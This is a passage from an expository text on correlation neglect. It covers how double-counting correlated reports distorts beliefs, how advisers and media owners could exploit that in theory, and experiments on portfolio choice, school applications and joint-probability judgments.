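The effective number also measures only what the receiver can learn from the estimates themselves. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines experts whose estimates depend on one another because they share information. As an illustration, suppose three builders estimate the average repair cost in a town. Each has seen 20 houses, 10 that all three have seen and 10 that only he has seen. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, so their estimates are worth those of 1.5 independent builders, or 30 houses. A naive receiver thinks he has learned from 60. Together the builders have seen 40 different houses, but their average gives the shared houses too much weight. A receiver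 who asks for their records as well as their conclusions can correct that.

People can easily put the wrong correlation into the formula. Broomell and Budescu report a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. In other studies the correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 among economic modelers. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts often isn't worth it.

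These are correlations between forecasts, however, and good forecasters agree partly because their forecasts follow the same true values. Suppose the thirteen forecasters made independent errors, and the variance of the true number of pages was 1.5 times the variance of each forecaster's errors. Their forecasts would still correlate at 0.60. Entering 0.60 for r would count them as 1.6 independent forecasters, although in terms of error variance they are equivalent to all thirteen.

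Hogarth (1978) has a version that does use the correlation between forecasts. It measures accuracy by how well the average forecast correlates with the truth:

accuracy of the average = accuracy of one forecast × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation between forecasts))

This formula gives the same results as Kahneman and Tversky's example of two aptitude tests, 0.57 if the tests are uncorrelated and 0.42 if they are correlated. Hogarth concludes that a new expert helps most by lowering the average correlation within the group, so a mediocre outsider can help more than a better expert who thinks like the others.

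Economists still use models that assume equal correlations. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, compare a model that assumes equally correlated errors to data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters to see how quickly the average forecast improves as the number of respondents grows.

### Wrong probabilities and right choices

Like neglect over states, double counting changes a decision only if the break-even probability lies between the naive and correct probabilities, which are 0.76 and 0.39 after five stories. Otherwise the naive probability, though wrong, still leads to the right choice.

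Computer scientists found the same thing with the naive Bayes classifier, which sorts items into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. It learns how common each feature is within each class, then multiplies these frequencies as if the features were independent given the class. They usually aren't; for example, spam that contains "lottery" is more likely than other spam to contain "winner".

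The program nevertheless worked well, and Domingos and Pazzani (1997) set out to explain why in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*. Under zero-one loss, a classifier loses one point for a wrong class and nothing for a right one, whatever probability it gave, so it only has to rank the true class first. Domingos and Pazzani (1996) had already shown in *Beyond Independence* that the classifier picks the best class in a much wider range of problems than those with independent features. For example, it is optimal for learning any rule of the form "this and that" or "this or that".

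The business magazine gives an award to every project that is both sustainable and profitable. Suppose a naive Bayes program learns this rule from the factory's true table, where 15% of projects win. Among the other 85%, 23.5% are sustainable and 17.6% are profitable, but none are both. The program treats the two qualities as independent among these projects, so for a project with both it compares 0.15 with 0.85 × 0.235 × 0.176 = 0.035. It therefore predicts an award with a probability of 81%, when the true probability is 100%. For every other project it predicts no award, because every winner has both qualities. It classifies every project correctly even though this probability is wrong.

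Programmers have used naive Bayes to sort texts, diagnose diseases and manage the performance of computer systems. Anyone who needs its probabilities as well as its classifications usually has to recalibrate the probabilities to match the outcomes of known cases.

Double counting never changes a receiver's choice in one simple case, where the prior odds are even, the break-even probability is one half, and every independent piece of evidence arrives the same number of times. The naive odds are then the correct odds raised to the power of that number. This keeps them on the same side of 1, so the receiver is overconfident but still chooses correctly.

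This result fails if the prior is uneven, because the naive receiver counts the prior once and the evidence several times, as happened with the five stories. It also fails if some sources are copied more than others, because those sources get too much weight. Suppose a favorable report with a Bayes factor of 3 arrives twice, and an independent unfavorable one with a factor of 0.2 arrives once. With even prior odds, the correct posterior odds are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, but the naive receiver gets 3 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.8 and makes the wrong choice.

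### An adviser who controls many reports

An adviser who knows that the receiver double-counts can choose which reports to copy. She can also harm the receiver more with reports that contradict one another than with copies.

Levy and colleagues analyze an adviser who commits in advance to a rule for producing many reports. The receiver knows how accurate each report is and interprets any one of them correctly, but he fails to see that the adviser has correlated them. In their main example, a question has two equally likely answers, A and B. The receiver acts on an answer if he is at least two-thirds sure of it and otherwise does nothing. The adviser wants him to act on the wrong answer.

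When the truth is A, the sender's best choice with one report is an accuracy of two-thirds, so the receiver acts on B one time in three. If the accuracy were lower, he wouldn't act, and if it were higher, the report would mislead him less often.

With two identical reports, each needs a Bayes factor of only √2 to convince him, because he multiplies the two factors and gets 2. An accuracy of 59% is enough, so when A is true he acts on B 41% of the time. More copies would let her lower the accuracy further, but they could never mislead him half the time, because a report that favors B must appear more often when B is true than when A is.

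With three reports, each two-thirds accurate, she can mislead him half the time by making them disagree. If the truth is A, all three reports favor A half the time. The other half of the time, one report chosen at random favors A and the other two favor B. Each report therefore favors A with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, which matches its stated accuracy, so he would find nothing wrong if he checked the reports one at a time. When they split, one report for B cancels the report for A, and the remaining report for B makes him two-thirds sure of B.

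With ten reports that are each 60% accurate, all ten favor A one-third of the time. Otherwise, four favor A and six favor B. In that case, the surplus of two reports for B makes the receiver 69% sure of B. The last two rows of the table extend the construction to more reports, using new calculations.

| Reports | Accuracy of each | Pattern that misleads | How often the receiver acts on the wrong answer |
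|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | – | 33% |
| 2 | 59% | two identical | 41% |
| 3 | 67% | 2 against 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 6 against 4 | 67% |
| 100 | 53% | 53 against 47 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 509 against 491 | 96% |

The receiver expects about 53 of 100 independent reports to favor the right answer, so if 53 favor B, he thinks B is likely. When A is right, the adviser only has to reduce the number of reports favoring A from the expected 53 to 47. This is a small change because such weak reports are wrong nearly half the time anyway. She keeps the average at about 53 by having all 100 favor A in the remaining 11% of cases.

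Levy and colleagues prove that this works for any finite number of states and any beliefs the adviser wants to create, including a different belief in each state. As the number of reports, m, grows, the probability that she succeeds approaches 1. In their proof, each report has one possible result for each of the n states, and the result that matches the true state has probability 1/n + 1/√m. Each report becomes less informative as m rises, but slowly enough that a small change in the mix of results can still produce any belief she wants.

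A receiver who knew the adviser's rule could not be fooled. A split of 47 for A and 53 for B happens only when A is true, so he could infer A with certainty from the same reports.

An adviser who wants the same action in every state needs only to send copies of one result to exploit correlation neglect. In the prosecutor example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and one investigation can produce convictions in at most 60% of cases. If the judge counts k copies of one result as k investigations, the formula of Levy and colleagues implies that the prosecutor can incriminate a share (3/7)^(1/k) of innocent defendants. Two copies raise the conviction rate to 76%, five to 89% and ten to 94%. With ten copies, the judge reaches the right verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 70% if she acquitted everyone.

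A Bayesian's posteriors average out to the prior, but the judge's do not, even with only two copies of the report. Her average probability of guilt is half of 76%, or 38%, although she starts at 30%. In an earlier working paper, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2018) show that an adviser can use two identical reports to move the average belief in any direction.

Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, because the adviser can commit to her rule, has as many reports as she wants and faces a receiver who sees no correlation. That receiver also never asks whether the pattern of reports is plausible. Ten independent reports with 60% accuracy would be unanimous about 0.6% of the time, while the adviser's are unanimous a third of the time. Anyone who compared a few such batches with his expectations would become suspicious, so an adviser is safer if she uses the trick only once.

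Even so, double counting leaves receivers more open to manipulation than other mistakes that theorists have studied in the same way. Levy and colleagues point out that an adviser cannot manipulate a receiver with a wrong prior to this extent, citing a similar example by Alonso and Câmara. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2026) consider receivers who move only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior after each report. Suppose two states are equally likely and an adviser wants the receiver to believe in one of them as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. No series of reports can raise the average belief of a receiver who underreacts in this way above 0.75, but an adviser can bring the average belief of a receiver who neglects correlation as close to 1 as she likes.

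### The media owner

The adviser in these examples chooses both the accuracy of her reports and the correlation between them. A newspaper group may have less freedom, since readers learn how reliable each paper is. In a separate paper with the same main title, Levy and colleagues study an owner of several outlets whose readers know how informative each outlet is but not that the outlets' content is correlated. They find that the owner should negatively correlate good news and positively correlate bad news.

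A new calculation shows why this can work. A government proposes a policy that has a 35% chance of succeeding. Each of four outlets publishes good news about it with probability 60% if it will succeed and 40% if it will fail, so good news has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and bad news one of 0.67. A reader supports the policy if she thinks success is at least as likely as failure. Three good stories and one bad one have a combined naive factor of 2.25, which raises her estimate from 35% to 55%. Two of each leave it at 35%, so she needs at least three good stories to support the policy.

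The fourth good story is wasted, because three are enough. Bad news does least harm on days when the policy has already lost her support. So the owner publishes either exactly three good stories or none:

| | Reader supports the policy | Reader judges it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 0% | 65% |
| Four independent outlets | 28% | 70% |
| Four identical outlets | 47% | 60% |
| Owner's best pattern | 63% | 58% |

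Three good stories appear 80% of the time if the policy will succeed and 53% of the time if it will fail. Each outlet carries three-quarters of these stories, so it runs a good story 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, which is its usual record. After three good stories, the reader believes the policy has a 55% chance of success, but the true chance is 45%, and she would judge policies better if she didn't read the news.

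A reader who sees only one outlet never supports the policy, because one good story raises her belief to only 45%. This fits Levy and colleagues' finding that an owner's power grows with the number of outlets but is constrained by readers' limited attention. They also find that readers always benefit when regulators break up a conglomerate, even if all the new owners have the same bias. In the example, replacing the owner with four who report independently of one another raises the share of correct judgments from 58% to 70%. But they also find that owners with diverse interests can make the news less informative for readers who neglect correlation. Levy and colleagues conclude that a measure of media bias has to include the correlation between outlets, since in cases like this one each outlet looks equally accurate whether or not an owner coordinates them.

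### Groups whose members repeat one another

Groups can double-count information even without an adviser, because people pass on what they have heard. In *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the failure to account for repetition in what other people say "persuasion bias".

Suppose three friends make equally reliable estimates of the cost of a new roof. Ann thinks it is $14,000, and Ben and Carl each think it is $7,000. The best estimate is the average, $9,333. Ann talks to both men, but they don't talk to each other. After each conversation, everyone takes the average of their own figure and those they heard.

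After one round, Ann has the best estimate, $9,333. Ben and Carl have each averaged her original $14,000 with their own $7,000, so they are at $10,500. If the friends understood what had happened, Ann would keep her estimate and the men would adopt it. Instead she averages it with theirs, even though her original estimate makes up half of each of theirs. She moves to $10,111, and after more rounds all three settle at $10,000.

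Ann's first estimate ends up with a weight of 3/7 when it should have 1/3. Her information was no better than the others', but more people listened to her. DeMarzo and colleagues find more generally that a person's influence depends on their position in the network as well as on their accuracy. They also find that when people discuss many issues, their remaining disagreements eventually line up along a single dimension, such as left to right. Someone's view on one issue then predicts their views on the others, even if the issues are logically unrelated.

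Double counting can also make people both more extreme and more certain. Suppose a voter is estimating the best position on a policy, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Her prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. She then hears ten opinions that average 1, each with an error variance of 4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten opinions are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and her estimate should move to 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If she treats them as independent, her estimate moves to 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.53. With twenty such opinions, it would move to 0.83, although the correct estimate would barely change, to 0.32.

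Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, build a theory on this mechanism and test it with a survey of more than 3,000 American adults. Overconfident people were more ideologically extreme, as the theory predicts, and also more likely to vote and to identify strongly with a party. The survey measures overconfidence, not double counting, so it supports the link between overconfidence and extremeness more directly than it supports double counting as the explanation. People may be overconfident for other reasons.

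### When double counting improves an election

Levy and Razin (2015), in *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behavior, and Information Aggregation*, argue that double counting can improve election results because it makes voters overconfident, and overconfident voters respond more to information. Some voters have political preferences so strong that correctly weighed evidence would never change their vote, but they vote on the evidence if they exaggerate it. Whether double counting improves the result depends on how preferences are distributed among voters.

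Suppose two large towns each vote on whether to build a flood wall, which is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. Each voter reads two reports that copy the same source. The source is right 60% of the time, and different voters have different sources. After two favorable reports, a voter should be 60% sure that the wall is a good idea, but one who counts the source twice will be 69% sure.

In each town, some people always vote yes and some always vote no. Others vote whichever way the news favors. The rest lean one way and vote against that leaning only if they are at least 65% sure it is wrong, and they become that sure only if they double-count the news.

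| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 20% | 15% |
| Always no | 20% | 35% |
| Follow the news | 30% | 30% |
| Lean | 30% (to no) | 20% (to yes) |
| Yes votes if the wall is good, correct weighing | 38% | 53% |
| Yes votes if the wall is bad, correct weighing | 32% | 47% |
| Yes votes if the wall is good, double counting | 56% | 45% |
| Yes votes if the wall is bad, double counting | 44% | 35% |

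If the voters in Town 1 weigh the evidence correctly, they never build the wall, because enough of them lean no to defeat it whatever the news. If they double count, the town votes the right way whether the wall is good or bad. In Town 2, correct weighing gives the right result because the people who lean yes happen to offset the surplus of committed opponents. Double counting makes those people follow the news instead, so they no longer offset the opponents, and the town rejects a good wall.

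Double counting also helps Town 1 only because its voters have different sources, so their mistakes largely cancel out across a large electorate. If the whole town relied on one source, double counting would lead the town to follow that source, which is wrong two times in five.

### Sources that each see one part of the state

Reports can also be related without copying, when each source sees a different fact and the facts are correlated. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, study a receiver who cares about the sum of several parts, each observed by a different source. One designer chooses all the sources' disclosure rules in advance, but no source sees what the others see. The receiver starts from the correct prior and updates correctly.

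Jia and colleagues mainly assume that the parts are independent. For example, suppose a system has two components, each equally likely to contribute +1 or −2, and a buyer adopts the system if she expects a total of at least 0. A vendor who could see both components when making a recommendation could get her to adopt 75% of the time. If a separate laboratory tests each component, the vendor can reach only 60%. They prove that, for independent parts and any number of sources, the designer's success rate with separate sources is at least p²/36, where p is the rate the designer could get with one source that sees everything.

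No such guarantee exists for correlated parts. Their proof uses three states, which look like this for one choice of numbers:

| Part 1 | Part 2 | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.05 |
| 8 | −9 | −1 | 0.45 |
| 0 | −9 | −9 | 0.50 |

A vendor who sees both parts can recommend every system in the first two rows. Their average total is exactly zero, so the buyer adopts 50% of the time. With two laboratories, she adopts less than 15% of the time, whatever rules the vendor gives them. The only systems worth buying have a part 1 of 0, but so do the worst systems. The buyer therefore adopts only if the report on part 2 would justify buying a system whose part 1 is 0. Among those systems, a part 2 of −9 is ten times as common as a part 2 of 9, so the second laboratory can give such a report to at most one in ten systems with a part 2 of −9. If 8 and 9 are replaced with larger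 numbers and the probabilities are adjusted to match, the adoption rate with two laboratories falls toward zero, while the rate with a vendor who sees both parts stays at 50%.

The buyer in this result knows how the parts are related. A new calculation with the same table shows that the vendor could do much better if she held the product prior, which treats the parts as independent. In this calculation, the first laboratory always reveals part 1, and the second passes every 9 and 89% of the −9s. A part 2 that passes is worth −8 on average. When part 1 is 8 and part 2 passes, the naive buyer expects a total of 0 and adopts, which happens 40% of the time. But a part 1 of 8 never occurs with a part 2 of 9, so every system she adopts has a total of −1, and a buyer with the correct prior would adopt none of them.

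## Testing whether people use a joint distribution

The vendor can exploit a naive buyer only if the buyer really treats the two parts as unrelated. Researchers can't see a person's prior, but they can change the correlation between two facts and check whether the person's choices change as they should. They can do this in two ways.

Experimenters can change the correlation while keeping the marginals fixed. For example, two shares might each stay as risky as before but start to fall on different days. An investor who dislikes risk and uses the joint distribution should now spread her money more evenly between them, while an investor with a product prior, who treats the shares as independent, sees no difference. If allocations change, people aren't ignoring the correlation completely. Neglect is one explanation if they don't change, but risk-neutral investors would also have no reason to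 react.

Alternatively, researchers can keep the attainable payoffs fixed and repackage them into assets with a different correlation. An investor with the correct prior should end up with the same payoffs as before, whatever her attitude to risk, while an investor with the product prior usually won't. A change in payoffs therefore rules out correct use of the joint distribution. It doesn't establish the product prior, because the payoffs of anyone who reacts to the packaging will also change. The most important example of such a reaction is the equal-split rule, or 1/n rule, of dividing money evenly among whatever assets are on offer.

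| What the researcher holds fixed | Correct prior | Product prior | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals | allocation changes, if the investor dislikes risk | allocation stays the same | allocation stays the same |
| Attainable payoffs | payoffs stay the same | payoffs change | payoffs change |

### Investors who saw the correlation but didn't use it

The early studies fixed the marginals and varied the correlation. Kroll, Levy and Rapoport (1988) gave different participants correlations between −0.8 and 0.8 and found no effect on how they divided their money. Kallir and Sonsino (2009), in *The Neglect of Correlation in Allocation Decisions*, also found no significant effect on allocations between two assets. But they asked participants for predictions too, and these changed drastically when the correlation became negative. Participants had noticed how the assets moved together, yet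 still seem to have based their allocations on each asset's own returns. They therefore neglected correlation more in their decisions than in their beliefs, whereas Senkov and Kerman's naive company has the wrong belief.

### Same payoffs, different packages

Eyster and Weizsäcker fixed the attainable payoffs instead. In each of eight problems, 146 students at the Technical University of Berlin divided 60 points between two assets. A random draw picked one of four equally likely states, and the assets paid according to the state. The students got no feedback, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen problem. Two of the problems used these assets, with payoffs in euros for anyone who invested all 60 points:

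| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| F | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| G | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

E and F are independent. G is identical to E, and H is half E and half F, so the correlation between G and H is 0.71. Any investor who dislikes risk should split her money equally between E and F, because this pays 18 in both middle states. In the G–H problem she gets the same payoffs by putting everything into H.

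In the G–H problem, an investor with the product prior wrongly thinks that moving a third of his money into G would cut the variance of his payoff from 18 to 12. It would raise the variance to 20, because G does badly in the states where H doesn't do well. An equal splitter puts half his money in G.

The students put 44% in G on average. In the E–F problem, their average portfolio was equivalent to having only 13% in G. The eight problems formed four such pairs, and in each pair the difference was far too large to be chance. Only one student chose equivalent portfolios in all four pairs, and 89 never did. The systematic shift in the averages is better evidence than these counts, because being one point off is enough to break a match.

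In the 2011 version, *Correlation Neglect in Financial Decision-Making*, Eyster and Weizsäcker show that this test is valid if people care only about the distribution of their payoffs, have one favorite portfolio in each problem, and consider each problem separately. People don't have to dislike risk or follow expected utility theory.

### Separating the product prior from the equal split

In the G–H problem, both errors push money into G, so we can't tell from the 44% which one the students made. Eyster and Weizsäcker therefore included pairs with a negative correlation. In those pairs, an investor who uses the product prior overlooks a hedge, which moves him away from an equal split. The table shows the share that each rule puts in the first asset, for the four problems with correlated assets.

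| Correlation | Correct prior | Product prior | Equal split | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.71 (G and H) | 0% | 33% | 50% | 44% |
| +0.45 | 25% | 36% | 50% | 55% |
| −0.71 | 40% | 33% | 50% | 38% |
| −0.55 | 83% | 93% | 67% | 78% |

In the last problem the students had to put at least two-thirds in the first asset, so 67% was as close to an equal split as they could get. When the correlation is negative, the two errors lie on opposite sides of the correct share, and the average choice falls between them, near that share. A researcher who ran only those two problems might conclude that students handle correlation well.

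A regression on both rules gave the equal split a weight of 0.56 and the product prior a weight of 0.18. Both weights were statistically significant, but adding the product prior to the equal split raised the share of variation explained only from 35% to 36%.

Eyster and Weizsäcker then estimated a model with two parameters. One measures how strongly people respond to the covariance between the assets, and the other measures how strongly they respond to differences in the assets' variances. The product prior has a covariance parameter of 0 and a variance parameter of 1, while the equal split has a variance parameter of 0. The best fit for the whole group had a covariance parameter of 0 and a variance parameter of 0.43, which means each variance is raised to the power 0.43, shrinking the differences between assets. This predicts 43% in G, compared with the observed 44%.

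In a model with two types of person, Eyster and Weizsäcker classified 91% of the students as roughly neglecting correlation and 9% as using the joint distribution correctly. But the 91% did not all hold the exact product prior. When the model allowed only the three pure types, 75% of students were classified as equal splitters and 16% as having the product prior. Both groups neglect correlation, since equal splitters use no information about risk, but only the smaller group fits the theory of the naive receiver.

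A further problem gives the product prior stronger support. It used two assets and three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| V | 10 | 12 | 30 |

Students chose between putting 52 points in U and 8 in V, or 26 in U and 34 in V. Under the product prior, the lopsided portfolio looks better at every level of payoff, so anyone with that prior should choose it. But the more even portfolio is safer, because U and V offset each other. Of 30 students, 29 chose the lopsided portfolio. Another 39 students saw the same two portfolios with the total payoff already worked out for each state, and only 20 of them chose the lopsided one. Taste for risk can't account for that gap, and neither can the equal-split rule, which favors the more even portfolio.

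In other problems, people's choices mostly reflect a habit of spreading money across assets. In a problem with three assets, X, Y and Z, a portfolio of two-thirds X and one-third Y paid more than Z in every state. Yet 117 of 136 students invested in Z, and the average shares of X, Y and Z were 40%, 31% and 29%. In two simpler problems, 242 students chose between two assets, one of which never paid more than the other and paid less in at least three of the four states. When the product prior hid this fact, 38% of them put some money in the worse asset, and 31% still did when it was plain even under the product prior. Most of this mistake therefore has a cause other than use of the product prior.

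### Reading a table and watching the returns

All these students read about the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber (2023), in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect in Investment Decisions*, tested whether people respond to correlation if they watch returns instead. The figures below come from the working paper, *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect* (Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, 2019). Its first experiment had 286 participants in a Frankfurt laboratory.

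Each participant divided a notional €10,000 between two assets and received a thousandth of the result. Asset 1 returned 5% on average. Asset 2 had the same distribution of returns, shifted down by one percentage point, so the only reason to buy it was to reduce risk. Each participant decided twice, once when the two assets' returns had a correlation of +0.6 and once when it was −0.6. Each asset's own distribution of returns was the same both times. Some participants saw a table with the probability of every pair of returns. Others clicked through 60 pairs drawn from the same joint distribution, shown as numbers or as colored bars.

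| | Table | 60 draws, numbers | 60 draws, bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Rise in asset 2's share when the correlation fell to −0.6 | −2.1 points | +7.4 points | +10.6 points |
| Said the assets moved in opposite directions (correlation −0.6) | 39% | 54% | 67% |
| Said the assets moved together (correlation +0.6) | 21% | 71% | 62% |

The people who read the table reacted slightly in the wrong direction, and the difference was not statistically significant. This design fixes the marginals, so their lack of response could mean that they didn't mind risk. But the researchers randomly assigned participants to the three groups, and the other two groups responded in the direction that risk aversion predicts.

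The researchers also tested more mundane explanations. People who watched returns spent longer on the information, about 108 seconds compared with 75, but those who spent less time than the median responded at least as strongly as the rest. The result also held in people's first decisions alone, and among participants whose 60 draws had a correlation close to the true one. A field experiment with private investors gave similar results. In a third experiment, with continuous returns, only the group that saw bars responded significantly.

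The table-readers' answers about how the assets moved suggest that many of them never correctly understood the joint distribution. This differs from what Kallir and Sonsino found. The question may partly explain the difference, since table-readers did shift their answers when the researchers asked whether asset 2 tends to rise or fall when asset 1 falls, though much less than the people who had watched.

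*Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) describes another experiment in which people watched outcomes. Participants valued one lottery after seeing draws from it and from a second lottery, knowing whether the two were independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. The researchers found no sign of the neglect that would arise if people valued a lottery by recalling similar cases. However, Bayesian reasoning couldn't explain the valuations when the correlation was negative.

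### School applications

Students in many countries apply to schools before they know the exam result that all the schools will use, so if one school rejects a student, another with a similar entry requirement probably will too. In the United Kingdom, university applicants keep a firm choice and an insurance choice, and 42% of those who applied before their results picked an insurance choice at least as demanding as the firm one. In Kenya, 36% of the strongest candidates listed a second-choice school that was more selective than their first. These choices look like correlation neglect, but students might have other reasons for them, and nobody can observe how much a student values each school.

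Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, removed that uncertainty by paying people. In their first experiment, 165 students at Penn State University applied to two of three imaginary colleges, which paid $10, $5 and $2.50 for admission. Admission depended on a test score between 0 and 99, drawn at random after students applied. Either all three colleges used the same score, or each had its own.

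In the main scenario with a single score, the best college requires a score of 50, the middle one requires 45 and the worst accepts everyone. If the best college rejects a student, her score is below 50, so the middle one accepts her 10% of the time. In the matching scenario with separate scores, the middle college requires 90, which also gives her a 10% chance. Applying to the top two colleges therefore gives the same odds in both scenarios and is worth $5.25 on average. Applying to the best and the worst is worth $6.25 and is also safer.

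| Requirements with one score | Requirements with separate scores | Chose the top two, one score | Chose the top two, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 45, 0 | 50, 90, 0 | 48.5% | 10.9% |
| 50, 55, 0 | 50, 100, 0 | 26.7% | 7.9% |
| Average of nine scenarios | | 43.5% | 23.4% |

In the main scenario, 37.6% of students switched from the safe list to the risky one when the colleges shared a score, and 2.4% switched the other way. When the researchers offered all nine pairs of lotteries directly, without colleges, students chose the lottery that matched the safe list 87.2% of the time. So most of them didn't want the gamble they took with their applications.

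The product prior only roughly explains choices in the main scenario. A student with that prior thinks the middle college has a 55% chance of accepting her after the best one rejects her, so the risky list looks worth $6.38, barely more than the safe list's $6.25. She might still prefer the safe list if she disliked risk, so the 48.5% share doesn't tell us how many students were naive. When the middle college requires 55, it can never accept a student whom the best one has rejected. Even under the product prior, the risky list is then worth $6.13, less than the safe one. The 27% who chose it must have liked risk or made some further mistake, and a few of them probably misread the rules, since 7.9% applied to a college that required a score of 100.

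Another of their experiments, with 165 online participants, comes closer to testing the product prior itself. The researchers drew the requirements at random, independently of whether the colleges shared a score. A risk-neutral person with the correct prior would have chosen the top two colleges 22 percentage points more often with separate scores than with a shared one. The participants did so 3 points more often. The researchers calculated the odds of each list twice, once correctly for a shared score and once as if each college had its own. The odds that assumed independence explained the choices well in both groups, while those that assumed a shared score had small and statistically insignificant effects, even for people whose colleges did share one.

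This is strong evidence that people chose as if they had multiplied, though the estimate describes an average participant, not each person. Rees-Jones and colleagues point out that it doesn't show why people chose this way. Someone may overlook that the scores are the same, or know it but fail to consider what a rejection implies about the score. In their theory, a naive student who may apply to two colleges can lose almost half of the value she could have got, but no more, for example by applying to two colleges with identical requirements.

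### Asking for the probability of both

Choices reveal beliefs only indirectly. Psychologists have asked people outright how likely two things are to happen together, and many of the answers don't come from multiplying the two separate probabilities.

In *Naive Probability*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) asked 42 people online about 16 pairs of possible events, such as a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon and a fall in terrorism. Each person estimated the probability of each event and of both together, in varying order. An earlier group of judges had rated the events in each pair as related, so multiplying the two events' probabilities was the wrong way to estimate the probability of both.

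The average estimates were 38% and 37% for the single events and 29% for both, whereas multiplying the two averages would give about 14%. In one pair, people gave a 19% chance that millions of people will live past 100, a 52% chance that the shortage of replacement organs will end, and a 22% chance of both. Rating both events as more likely than one of them is the conjunction fallacy, which no joint distribution allows. Khemlani and colleagues conclude that people often take a rough average of the two probabilities. They had already reported this pattern in *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012), where people showed it in words, without numbers.

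| When the question about both events came | Close to the product | Estimates that fit no joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 61% |
| Between the single events | 26% and 30% | 49% and 51% |
| Last | 42% | 46% |

People multiplied more often when they had just written down the two single estimates. The criterion was generous, since an answer counted as close to the product if it was within 12.5 points of it. With single estimates of 38% and 37%, anything from 2% to 26% would count. A rule that allowed averaging for the impossible answers and multiplication for the others fitted best, but the comparison favors this rule because its method depends on the kind of answer the person gave. Fisk and coauthors propose instead that most people estimate the probability of a joint event by a partly random adjustment.

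In another experiment, 43 people estimated how likely one event was if another happened. Someone who thought the events were independent would give the same number as for the event alone. For events that the earlier judges thought should become more likely, the average estimate was 43% for the event alone and 39% given the other event. For those that should become less likely, the averages were 35% and 30%. The average estimate therefore fell by about the same amount whichever way the judges thought it should move. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that some participants disagreed with the judges about which events were related and how.

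People do better when they can see the cases. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed 45 Princeton students sets of 20 colored shapes, four times for one second each, too briefly for them to count the shapes. They then asked, for example, what share of the shapes were red, what share were red squares, and what share of the red shapes were square.

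| | True | Estimate | True | Estimate | True | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30% | 31% | 60% | 58% | 90% | 86% |
| Red and square | 10% | 19% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Square, among the red | 33% | 35% | 67% | 63% | 89% | 82% |

The students overestimated the share of red squares in two of the three kinds of set, but they judged the share of squares among the red shapes quite accurately. They evidently didn't get the second share by dividing their estimate for red squares by their estimate for red shapes, which would have given 70% on average for the first kind of set. Zhao and colleagues never asked what share of all the shapes were square, so we can't tell from their data whether anyone estimated the share of red squares by multiplying the share of red shapes by the share of squares.

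The direct test for neglect compares a person's stated joint probability with the product of their marginals. If people tend to overestimate combinations, someone who doesn't know that two facts are related will often state a joint probability above the product, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that they had noticed a positive correlation. Researchers could measure this bias by asking the same person about two facts that really are independent. Asking for the conditional probability instead avoids the bias, at least where people have seen the cases.

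### Do people count, misperceive or distrust correlation?

People who appear to neglect correlation may be tracking something other than the correlation coefficient. *Is Correlation Neglect Bad for Portfolio Diversification?* (Chen, 2025) reports that investors in experiments by Ungeheuer and Weber (2021) understood that assets were related but behaved as if they counted how often the assets moved in the same direction. This count can be high even when the correlation is negative. Suppose that in ten years two shares both rise 2% four times and both fall 2% four times. In the other two years, one gains 10% while the other loses 10%, and each share gains once. They move together in eight years out of ten, but their correlation is −0.72. An investor who counts will see little point in holding both, although an equal split would cut the variance by 86% compared with holding one share.

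If the factory company counted how often sustainability and profit agree, it would find 65%. Because both are yes-or-no facts, this number and the two marginals determine the whole joint distribution. To judge whether the two are correlated, the company would still have to compare 65% with the 56% expected if they were independent. Two unrelated facts that are each true 90% of the time agree 82% of the time, so someone who looked only at the count would wrongly see a strong connection. The Frankfurt experiment can't separate counting from a response to correlation, because changing the joint distribution changed both the agreement rate and the correlation.

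A second possibility is that people hold a wrong belief about the correlation. Ellis and Piccione (2017) analyze an investor who may misperceive how the returns of her assets are related, and assuming independence is only one way to do so. The Berlin data are evidence against the idea that people merely underestimate the strength of the correlation, since Eyster and Weizsäcker's model allowed any response to covariance between none and the correct one, and the estimate for most students was none. But the model didn't allow responses outside that range, so it couldn't have detected students who exaggerated a correlation or got its sign wrong. The Frankfurt answers are consistent with such errors, because most people who read the table failed to say that the assets moved together when they did.

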